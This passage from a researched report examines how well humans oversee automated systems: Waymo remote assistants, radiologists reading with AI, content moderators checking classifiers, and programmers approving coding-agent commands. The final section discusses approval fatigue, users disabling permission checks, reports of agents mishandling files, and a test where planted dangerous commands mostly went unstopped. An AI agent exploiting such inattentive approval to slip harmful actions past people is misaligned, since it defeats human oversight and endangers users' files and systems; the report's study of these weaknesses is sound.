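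None of the five concerns fatigue or intoxication, although Markey had asked about both and the replies differ widely on both. The report gives much more attention to connection delays. For example, it says Waymo's signals take 250 milliseconds to travel one way to its overseas agents and 150 to its American ones. A single lapse of attention on the standard reaction test adds at least twice as much delay as the 100 milliseconds added by the extra distance to the Philippines. Neither delay matters much while a car is standing still, but a senator who worries about connection delays has at least as much reason to worry about lapses of attention.

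On the facts so far, it looks unlikely that the agent in the school-bus incident lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture, though the report also raises these possibilities. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence. A picture delayed by a fraction of a second should have made little difference, because the car had stopped and the signals stayed on.

On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He accepts in his letter that assistants may make self-driving cars safer, but raises concerns about their location, their qualifications and connection delays. He does not mention fatigue or sobriety. Axios reported that he was also working on legislation.

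The NTSB also began investigating another Waymo car that had passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. As of September 2026, it had not published a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In Tempe, the NTSB reconstructed the operator's sleep, shifts and phone use over several days. If it does the same for the agent in Michigan, it could establish whether fatigue contributed to the wrong answer.

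## Radiologists who read images with AI

Radiologists examine X-rays and other scans for signs of disease, and some now use AI to help. Breast screening is the best place to study the effects of long hours on these radiologists, because hospitals record the time of every decision and later learn which women had cancer. Companies that employ remote assistants publish no comparable data.

Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Hospitals can use AI to replace one of the two readers, or to sort the images by risk so that two people read the suspicious ones and one person reads the rest. They can also use it as a filter that reports normal images without anyone looking at them. Except when used as a filter, the software may also mark suspicious spots for the person to check. Most of the evidence on long reading sessions comes from people who worked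 without AI, and it contradicts much of what laboratory research on vigilance would predict.

### The reading-order trial

English screening centres give readers mammograms in batches, typically of about 35 women. Two readers judge separately whether to recall each woman for further tests, and both normally go through the batch in the same order. The trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as skilled, pressured, repetitive and often intellectually unchallenging. If the readers' vigilance declined over a batch, both would be least vigilant for the same women at the end. Having one reader start from the end would be an inexpensive way to avoid this overlap.

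Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this remedy with 360 readers at 46 centres, who examined the mammograms of 1,194,147 women. A computer randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to the same order or to opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches both readers went backwards, so a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in.

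Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Based on records from eight centres, the researchers had expected opposite orders to detect one more cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 points). The whole interval is below that figure, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

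The batches were probably long enough to show a decline. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the vigilance decrement should have appeared by then. In 30 of the centres the second reader could easily see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed that decision. Individual readers were also about as likely to detect a cancer at the 40th case as at the first, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case.

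The result surprised the researchers because experiments had found a vigilance decrement even with medical images. It supports Hancock's objection that laboratories largely create the decrement. A mammogram also stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas the pointer on Mackworth's clock made its double jump whether or not anyone was looking, and this difference may matter more than motivation.

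### Up to 200 cases without a break

Many readers go straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's time records to reconstruct these longer sessions, counting any 20-minute gap between decisions as a break. They also had records of cancers diagnosed in the three years after screening. Over 200 consecutive cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The number of cancers detected did not change significantly.

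Like the habitual approver, the radiologists had become less inclined to flag a problem but no worse at telling normal images from abnormal ones. Here the shift looks useful. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the two recall rates would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled unnecessarily.

The evidence that readers miss no more cancers is weaker than the 2024 paper's conclusion suggests. Its estimate is that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Two hundred cases are 40 such steps, and

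0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92, with a range from 0.994⁴⁰ ≈ 0.79 to 1.0008⁴⁰ ≈ 1.03.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 21% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. Over 100 cases, the central estimate is a fall of about 4%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast with their own, found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 cases. The two countries' results may differ less than they seem. In both, false alarms fell far more than detected cancers.

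Readers could also take a break when they felt tired, so the long sessions probably came from people who were still coping. The researchers found that recalls and reading time fell in the same way in sessions of every length, but this doesn't show what would happen if a manager made everyone read 200 cases in a row. They advise letting readers choose the length of their sessions. Rules for similar work are stricter, with breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in English cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening.

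The 2016 trial also allows a rough check on the effect of caseload over a whole day. Across its two groups combined, readers detected cancer in 0.85% of women, whether both readers read the batch first that day or both read it later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not record the readers' working hours, breaks or how tired they felt, so this result is reassuring only about ordinary working days.

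These findings should not be applied to radiologists who read emergency scans at night. Parikh and Lexa (2026) point out in *Radiologist burnout* that urgent stroke and trauma scans interrupt other work and demand intense effort, and they cite several studies in support of workload limits to reduce medical errors. Emergency radiologists can't choose when the next patient arrives, and at night they also work against their body clocks.

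### What AI does to the workload

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Its software sorted mammograms by risk, sent them to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

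*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an earlier analysis of the same trial found a 44.3% reduction in reading work, and that a Danish programme had a 33.5% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown higher cancer detection.

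How much AI reduces work depends on how a hospital uses it, and each extra recall creates more work for someone later. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 pooled analysis, found that using AI to sort cases reduced recalls by 11% without changing cancer detection. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, largely because some hospitals recalled every woman flagged by either the reader or the software.

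Even a large cut in reading time may give radiologists little relief. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study from 2026, estimated that halving the time spent on screening mammograms would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. Radiologists read each screening examination in 30 to 60 seconds and spend much of their day on other tasks.

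### Following a wrong suggestion

A radiologist who accepts whatever the software suggests is no longer giving an independent opinion, and experiments show that many radiologists accept wrong suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, the least experienced radiologists judged only 19.8% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

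Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment. The software sometimes marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the software, but only 23% when they saw its false marks. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. With nine readers and 30 readings per group, the experiment is too small to show that experts are immune to false marks.

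The benefits of good suggestions can outweigh this harm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, found that correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. On the overall figures, the feedback would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about a quarter of the time. So AI can improve screening as a whole even where automation bias is common and some patients get wrong readings from radiologists who would have been right without the software.

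AI can also make people read images faster. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, published in 2024, AI cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Readers raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity fell by 7%. This loss may not occur in practice, because cancer was far more common in the experiment's images than in real screening, and the Swedish trial found higher sensitivity with AI.

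None of these experiments compared rested readers with tired ones, so it is still unknown whether fatigue makes radiologists more likely to follow bad advice. The sleepless students in Berlin checked their diagnostic aid more carefully, but checking took only a few seconds and they had no queue of patients. Radiologists may need more time to disagree with the software than to agree with it. According to Parikh and Lexa, some now explain in their reports why they overruled a false alarm. Writing this explanation is extra work, which gives radiologists a small incentive to accept the alarm at the end of a long day.

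### AI and burnout

Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment caused by work stress. It differs from tiredness on a particular shift, though the two may well occur together. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists at hospitals across China in 2023 and compared those who used AI regularly or consistently with those who used it rarely or never.

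Before any adjustment, 42.9% of the AI users and 37.3% of the other radiologists met the definition of burnout. But the AI users also worked longer hours and read more images per day. After the researchers weighted the two groups to make them similar, the figures were 40.9% and 38.6%, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. Their main analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.20, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.30, which does not mean that burnout was 20% more common among AI users. Consistent users had an odds ratio of 1.39 compared with people who rarely or never used AI. The link between AI use and burnout was stronger among radiologists who knew little about AI or didn't much like it.

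Liu and colleagues surveyed each radiologist only once, so they cannot show whether AI use or burnout came first. They acknowledge that exhausted radiologists may have turned to AI for help. They also relied on radiologists' own reports of how often they used AI. Parikh and Lexa describe another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burned out. Perhaps AI is a burden at first but helps with practice, or perhaps burned-out radiologists leave or stop using it. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

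### When the easy cases disappear

Most screening images are normal, and many are easy to judge. If software removes the easy ones, radiologists read fewer images, but a larger share of them is difficult. Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, warn that AI could take away the "restorative low-load intervals" in a radiologist's day.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a 2025 German study, provides figures for estimating the size of the change. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on each of these, 30 seconds on each untagged examination, and 99 seconds on those where the software warned them of a possible cancer. The table shows a list of 1,000 examinations before and after a filter removes the tagged ones. It treats the typical times as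 averages, leaves out the warnings, and assumes that six of the women have cancer and that the filter removes none of their examinations.

| | Everything read | Tagged images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,000 | 433 |
| Reading time | 6.1 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Average time per examination | 22 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Women with cancer | 1 in 167 | 1 in 72 |

The filter removes 57% of the examinations but only 41% of the reading time, because the ones it removes are quick to read. Each hour of reading then no longer includes these easy images.

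Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that using software to filter out normal X-rays could leave radiologists with a disproportionate number of complex cases, which could increase fatigue and the risk of error. British regulations still require a person to sign every report, though a product made by the company Oxipit has European approval to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would still see some normal X-rays, because software set to catch over 99% of abnormal ones recognises only 28% to 67% of normal ones. But these would be the normal X-rays that the software could not confidently clear, and they may be harder for people too.

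Readers' standards may also shift. Nash and colleagues suggest that regular practice on normal images keeps radiologists confident about calling an image normal. There is a hint of this in the English data, where readers recalled fewer women as they worked through mostly normal lists, with no clear drop in the cancers they found. A reader who sees few normal images might keep recalling as many women as at the start of a session. However, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues draw on a theory that people search less thoroughly when their target is rare. If that theory is right, making cancers more common in the list could lead readers to look harder and find more of them, though with more effort and more false alarms.

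The usual reply to these worries is that fewer cases leave more time for each. A reader who still had the full 6.1 hours for the remaining 433 examinations could spend 51 seconds on each one instead of 30, or could read at the old pace and rest for two and a half hours.

Hospitals decide whether this happens, and they have strong reasons to use the time for something else. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to figures that Nash and colleagues cite, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, suggested that AI could free radiologists for "other clinical tasks". Can and Nawabi expect managers to respond to efficiency gains by raising targets unless departments protect breaks or cap workloads. A hospital with a long queue of patients can reasonably decide that reading more scans does more good than giving its staff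 a rest, but then it shouldn't count on extra time per case to offset the harder work.

The Swedish trial does not settle the matter, because its software mainly reduced the number of second readings, and at least one radiologist still read every woman's images, including the easy ones. Nash and colleagues present an argument but no measurements of tired readers. A direct test would have some radiologists read a filtered list and others a full one for the same number of hours, then compare their errors late in the day.

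Nash and colleagues propose giving radiologists more frequent breaks and leaving a random selection of normal images in their list. They also recommend that radiologists re-read a random sample of the software's normal reports, so the same images could be used to find the software's mistakes.

### Checks on skill and checks on alertness

English screening centres check their readers closely, mostly for skill. According to the 2016 trial report, readers need accreditation, must judge at least 5,000 cases a year, compare their results with their peers' and take an annual test on a standard set of images. Centres review cancers that appear between screenings, and they check the display screens and reading room lighting every month. The report lists no requirements for rest or sobriety, though hospitals may have separate rules for all their staff.

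American reactor operators, by contrast, face random drug and alcohol tests, limits on their hours and assessments when they seem tired. These measures check a person's condition on a particular day, which audits of a reader's results can't reveal. In the 2024 analysis, about 10 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or within three years, so a reader who judges 200 cases in a day sees about two cancers. If that reader is drunk or exhausted and misses one, the result looks like bad luck. A year's minimum caseload contains about 50 cancers, which is enough to identify a consistently poor reader but not one who has a few bad days.

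Double reading protects patients when one reader is unfit, even if nobody knows which one. An AI that replaces one of the two human readers doesn't tire, so it could protect patients better at the end of a long shift, when both human readers might be tired. This depends on the remaining reader taking the AI's correct warnings seriously and questioning its wrong ones.

Hospitals could also plant test cases, as airports do with images of simulated weapons. They would learn more about a reader's alertness on a given day from ten planted mammograms than from two real cancers whose outcome might not be known for three years. Readers in England already take an annual test on cases with known results, but they know it is a test and can choose to take it when they are rested.

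## Content moderators who review automated decisions

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in 2023 that its moderators handled more than two million posts a day at over 20 sites, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. Yet *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) describes the work as largely invisible to the public. Most of the evidence about moderators' condition comes from journalists, from lawyers suing the platforms and from the companies that employ the moderators, and little comes from independent researchers.

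### From the classifier to the queue

A classifier is software that estimates whether a post breaks a rule. Platforms use classifiers to remove some posts automatically and send others to a queue, where a person confirms or reverses the classifier's decision. Posts that users report also go into the queue. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), YouTube and Spotify, for example, use software to sort comments into groups such as public, held for review and likely spam, and leave the ambiguous ones to people.

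*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes tools that group near-identical posts for moderators and mark the part of a video most likely to break a rule. These tools save time, but a moderator who watches only the marked part will miss a violation elsewhere in the video.

Moderators work much like approvers, but with little time for each decision.

### Pace and accuracy scores

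For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor with about 1,000 people moderating Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. One moderator, whom he calls Miguel, judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had no quota, but managers asked him for an explanation if his total fell into the 200s. He had two 15-minute breaks, a 30-minute lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" to recover from distressing posts. Queuing for the toilets took up much of the breaks. Hours vary between contractors, and DW's *Africa's content moderators want compensation for job trauma* cites a report that moderators at one subcontractor reviewed disturbing material for eight to ten hours a day.

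Every week, auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions. Facebook wanted them to agree with him at least 95% of the time, and his job was at risk if they didn't. Removing the right post for the wrong reason also counted as an error. The Phoenix site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Creative Loafing Tampa reported that the target at another Cognizant site, in Tampa, was 98% and that moderators regularly missed it.

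These audits are too small to show whether a moderator was fit to work on a particular day. Miguel's auditors checked about 11 of his decisions a day. If exhaustion tripled his error rate from 5% to 15%, the chance that they would still find no more than one error that day would be

0.85¹¹ + 11 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.49, or about half.

The weekly score is also unreliable. With 55 audited decisions a week, a moderator who agrees with the auditors exactly 95% of the time in the long run will miss the target in about half of all weeks by chance.

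Pooled audits of moderators' decisions could show how accuracy changes with hours of work. If 1,000 moderators each have 50 decisions audited a week, that gives 50,000 audited decisions, or about 6,000 for each hour of an eight-hour shift. Within a few weeks, an analyst could detect a one-percentage-point fall in accuracy between the first hour and the last. The same data could show whether people make more errors after a run of violent videos. Nobody appears to have published either analysis.

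Even that analysis would measure whether moderators and auditors agree, not whether they are right. Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. An auditor at the end of the same long shift might easily make the same mistake.

The work can also change what moderators believe. One former auditor told Newton that he came to believe 9/11 was not a terrorist attack after seeing many videos that claimed this. Another auditor promoted the idea that the Earth is flat. A moderator with such a belief could pass any drug or readiness test and still judge false posts poorly. An auditor who shared the belief would not mark the moderator's wrong decisions as errors.

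### Distress among moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company that serves the entertainment industry. On a scale of psychological distress from 0 to 40, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2% of students in an earlier study. In the researchers' previous survey, which was anonymous and open to anyone online, 34.6% of moderators scored in that range. The newer figure is more trustworthy because most of the company's moderators replied, which makes it less likely that the respondents were mainly the unhappiest ones.

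Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but the weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw such content less often, so the difference seems to lie in daily exposure. The distress may also have come first, because the survey counted content that moderators found distressing, and someone already struggling may find more content distressing.

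Moderation doesn't make everyone unhappy. Of the 89 people who had moved into it from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

Distress also affects fitness for duty. Spence and DeMarco cite earlier interviews in which moderators described intrusive thoughts, disturbed sleep and a sense of detachment. Limiting hours does little for moderators who lose sleep over what they watched at work. Detachment might also make moderators slower to object to automated decisions, if an image has to be more shocking before they see it as a violation, but no one seems to have tested this.

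### The Kenyan diagnoses

About 185 people who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama are suing both companies. A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, and a law firm filed his reports in court in December 2024 (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that 81% of those he evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and he named their work as the main cause.

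All the people Kanyanya examined were suing, so the 81% can't be generalized to all moderators. Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) puts their claim at $1.6 billion. Kanyanya also examined them about a year after they had stopped moderating, and losing their jobs may have made their condition worse. Still, 81% of 140 is about 113 people, which would be a serious problem at one site even if all their former colleagues were well.

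The companies have an equally strong interest in giving the opposite account. Sama has said it offered unlimited mental health support and wages four times the local minimum. Meta says it requires contractors to provide trained counsellors on site.

In 2023 a Kenyan court ordered the companies to provide proper medical and psychological care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2023). In 2026, after the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, one of the moderators said they had still received no mental health care, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) covered the dispute that November.

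Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, and Meta's settlement of a case over psychological injuries.

### Alcohol and drugs

Newton's interviews are the main evidence that moderators work while intoxicated. A former moderator he calls Li said he used a marijuana vaporizer at work almost daily, and that small groups often smoked outside during breaks and went back to work high. Another remembered a colleague telling the counsellor that he was "drinking to forget", and said the counsellor did not pursue it.

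Facebook said such stories did not reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors. It invited Newton to the site, where five moderators, with their boss sitting beside them, told him they felt safe and supported. Neither group of interviews can show how common drug use was, because the first dozen people had agreed to speak to a reporter despite their confidentiality agreements, and the other five had reason to please their employer.

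The Standard reported that at least 40 of the moderators in the Kenyan case were misusing alcohol, illegal drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills to cope with trauma. That is more than a fifth of the claimants, but the figure doesn't show how many did so while still moderating.

No survey since 2019 appears to give a rate of substance use among content moderators. Spence and DeMarco's questionnaire covered substance use, but they report it only as part of a score for "avoidant coping", which also includes denial. Moderators with higher scores were more distressed. This could be because they drink when the work upsets them, or because drinking makes them more distressed.

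The testing programmes at nuclear plants treat drug use as a danger that workers bring to the job. If moderating leads people to drink or take drugs, dismissing those who fail a test removes the people the job has harmed and exposes new ones to the same videos. In Phoenix, dismissal would also have ended their counselling, which Cognizant stopped providing on the day people left. An employer still shouldn't let an intoxicated moderator decide what stays online, but could move that person to other work and continue the support.

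The work has not been proven to cause moderators' cannabis use. Many moderators are young and badly paid, and some would use cannabis in any job. Comparing them with call-centre staff of the same age and pay, who don't see violent material, would help settle the question.

### Counselling, blurring and breaks

Employers offer counselling and paid wellness time, screen applicants for their ability to cope, and sometimes blur images. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used the wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from seeing other people's suffering) but were not significantly less distressed overall. Counselling may help more than these results suggest, because people who seek it may have been worse off to begin with.

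About three in ten moderators had at least some doubt that the counselling service was confidential, and they were considerably more distressed than the rest. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that others avoid counselling for fear of traumatizing the counsellor. Li complained that the counsellors in Phoenix waited for moderators to notice that they were "broken", which many didn't. Fatigue reporting has the same weakness, because it depends on people noticing their own fatigue.

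The outsourcing company TaskUs has studied its own resilience programme, which teaches moderators during paid time how to handle stress. Savio, Balammal and colleagues followed 311 of its moderators in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025). Between the moderators' first three months in the job and their second year, secondary trauma did not change significantly, and burnout rose by about one point on a scale from 10 to 50.

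The researchers think the programme probably had a protective effect, but they all work for TaskUs. They also had no comparison group, because they considered it unethical to withhold support. Only 131 of the 311 participants completed the last survey. If the worst affected had left by then, the average would look stable even if the job had harmed people.

Better evidence supports altering the images that moderators review. Savio and colleagues summarize three studies in which blurring or filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. Another team showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress. Spence and DeMarco recommend mandatory breaks and rotation between types of content, but did not test either.

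In all these studies, the main evidence for or against a measure is how moderators feel. An employer who wants to know whether a longer break improves decisions would have to look at the audits.

### What contractors and confidentiality hide

Platforms often leave moderation to contractors, just as Waymo contracts out its overseas remote assistance. The platform then sees an accuracy score. The contractor sees who is exhausted but has little reason to tell the platform, which might conclude that the contractor can't do the work. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant's managers discouraged them even from raising questions about the rules with Facebook.

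Facebook said in 2019 that it required wellness breaks for moderators and regularly checked sites, according to Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor*. But announced visits may reveal little. One source told Newton that new motivational posters had gone up at the Phoenix site the day before he visited.

Moderators there had signed agreements not to discuss their work or even acknowledge that Facebook was the client. Such agreements protect users' private data and shield moderators from people angry about a deleted post. But they also make it risky to tell a journalist about working 12 hours at a screen. Moderators felt unable to talk about the job even at home.

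Researchers face the same secrecy. Spence and DeMarco can't share their data because the company doesn't want them to, and they note that findings about employees' mental health could expose a company to lawsuits.

Contracting also makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the moderators' claims because it did not operate in Kenya or employ them directly. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2024, two years after the first suit.

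In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a contract. By then, the work there was mainly labelling data for AI. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* reports that some staff blamed colleagues who had described their work on Meta's smart glasses to Swedish journalists. Whether or not the interviews influenced Meta's decision, workers who believe they led to the layoffs are likely to hesitate before reporting a tired colleague.

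### Fewer moderators and different cases

In 2025 TikTok announced that it would cut several hundred jobs from its British workforce of about 2,500. Its software already removed over 85% of the content that broke its rules, according to Mezha's *TikTok звільняє сотні модераторів через впровадження ШІ*, and TikTok said it wanted moderators to see less graphic material. In March 2026 Meta said that over several years it would rely less on contractors and let AI take on work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content", as Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot* reports. Meta's remaining staff will design, train and evaluate the software, and decide critical cases such as appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*.

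Automated filtering could benefit moderators. In radiology, software that filters out normal images leaves people with harder ones, but in moderation it may also remove the most distressing material, depending on what still reaches a person. Reports to the police presumably include some of the worst material, and a small team that handles only those reports would see it every day. Spence and DeMarco link that level of exposure to distress.

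The amount of work is also uncertain. Meta employees described "skeleton teams" after layoffs removed half or two-thirds of the staff in some groups, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. If a team loses two-thirds of its people, each remaining person's caseload triples unless the software sends the team fewer cases, and it would have to send two-thirds fewer to keep the caseload the same. The employees said that the software handled nuance badly, especially outside English, which would tend to produce more appeals.

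Meta replied that in its tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people. If people got 8% of decisions wrong, as the 92% agreement in Phoenix might suggest, the software would get about 7% wrong. A gap that small could depend on how tired or rushed the people in the comparison were. Meta's figure doesn't show whether moderators with more sleep and a full minute for each post would match the software.

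People who review appeals know what the software decided before they look at the case, which makes automation bias more likely. They also see only the mistakes that users appeal, such as wrongly closed accounts. If the software wrongly leaves a violent video online, a moderator may never see it unless someone reports it.

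## People who approve the actions of software agents

A software agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps. An agent asked to fix a bug may search the files, edit several, install a package, run tests and upload the result. Some of these steps could do damage, so most agents stop before them and ask for approval, usually from the person who set the task. A programmer approves an agent's commands in the middle of other work, without the shifts, audits and supervisor that content moderators have, and may not think of it as a job at all.

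### How an agent asks for permission

A typical request displays the command the agent wants to run, perhaps with a line of explanation, and the user answers yes or no. Often the user can also tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the 15 commercial systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise ask about each command or each call to an outside service. OpenAI's Codex can instead act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and ask only when an action would reach outside it.

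Agents make many approval requests because they work in small steps and much faster than people do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another said there was no way to go through all the requests. Someone who runs several agents at once has to answer requests from each of them.

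Many people respond by turning off approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. These reports can't show how often turning off requests leads to harm, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

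### What approval rates show

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of the actions it proposed, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to an Anthropic figure from August 2026. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, so the apparent fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could have occurred because people became less careful, the agent's proposals improved, or the company counted differently.

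The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that many users click through by reflex, which is how Anthropic interprets it. The rate depends mostly on how people treat harmless requests. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.5% of all requests, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 of the 1,000, six times as many as are dangerous, and might still have approved all five dangerous ones.

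Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic offers this as evidence that people examine plans more closely than commands. They probably do, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so even someone who read both with equal care would probably reject more plans than commands.

Planting dangerous requests is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests.

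Each tester met only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who had answered 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were working in a test environment that held nothing of their own, so they could reasonably have cared less about what a command would delete. Anthropic was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The company hasn't published how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they couldn't recognise a dangerous command or had stopped looking.

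Even with these doubts, the testers did poorly almost from the beginning, perhaps because they were already in the habit of clicking yes or couldn't tell from the command what it would do. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Changes in attention during the session therefore account for about 36 of the 910 misses.

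Programmers' own accounts are slightly more favorable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is sensible but can miss dangerous requests that don't look like these.

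### Tiredness or habit

Developers use the term "approval fatigue" for approving repeated requests without examining them. Despite the name, tiredness is only one of two plausible explanations. On the depletion account, each decision uses up some mental energy, so approvers get worse over a day and recover with rest. On the habit account, people learn that requests are nearly always harmless and stop examining them, whether or not they are tired.

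The best-known evidence for depletion comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 three researchers reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by its end, and about 65% again after a food break. Critics replied that the cases were not in random order, because prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom win parole, tended to come last before a break. Another critic used a simulation to show that part of the drop would appear if judges merely avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer.

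The evidence is weaker for the wider theory, ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited reserve. Two large replications, published in 2016 and 2021, each involved more than 20 laboratories and found effects close to zero. This removes most of the support for the idea that making decisions is what exhausts people. The volunteers did a tiring task for only minutes, so the results don't rule out a decline after eight hours of work, and there is good evidence that long hours awake impair attention.

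The parole study is also an awkward fit for approvers. Tired judges supposedly fell back on refusing parole, which left the prisoner where he was, while tired approvers supposedly fall back on saying yes. Both could be explained by tired people choosing whatever is easiest, but then someone has to work out beforehand which answer that is.

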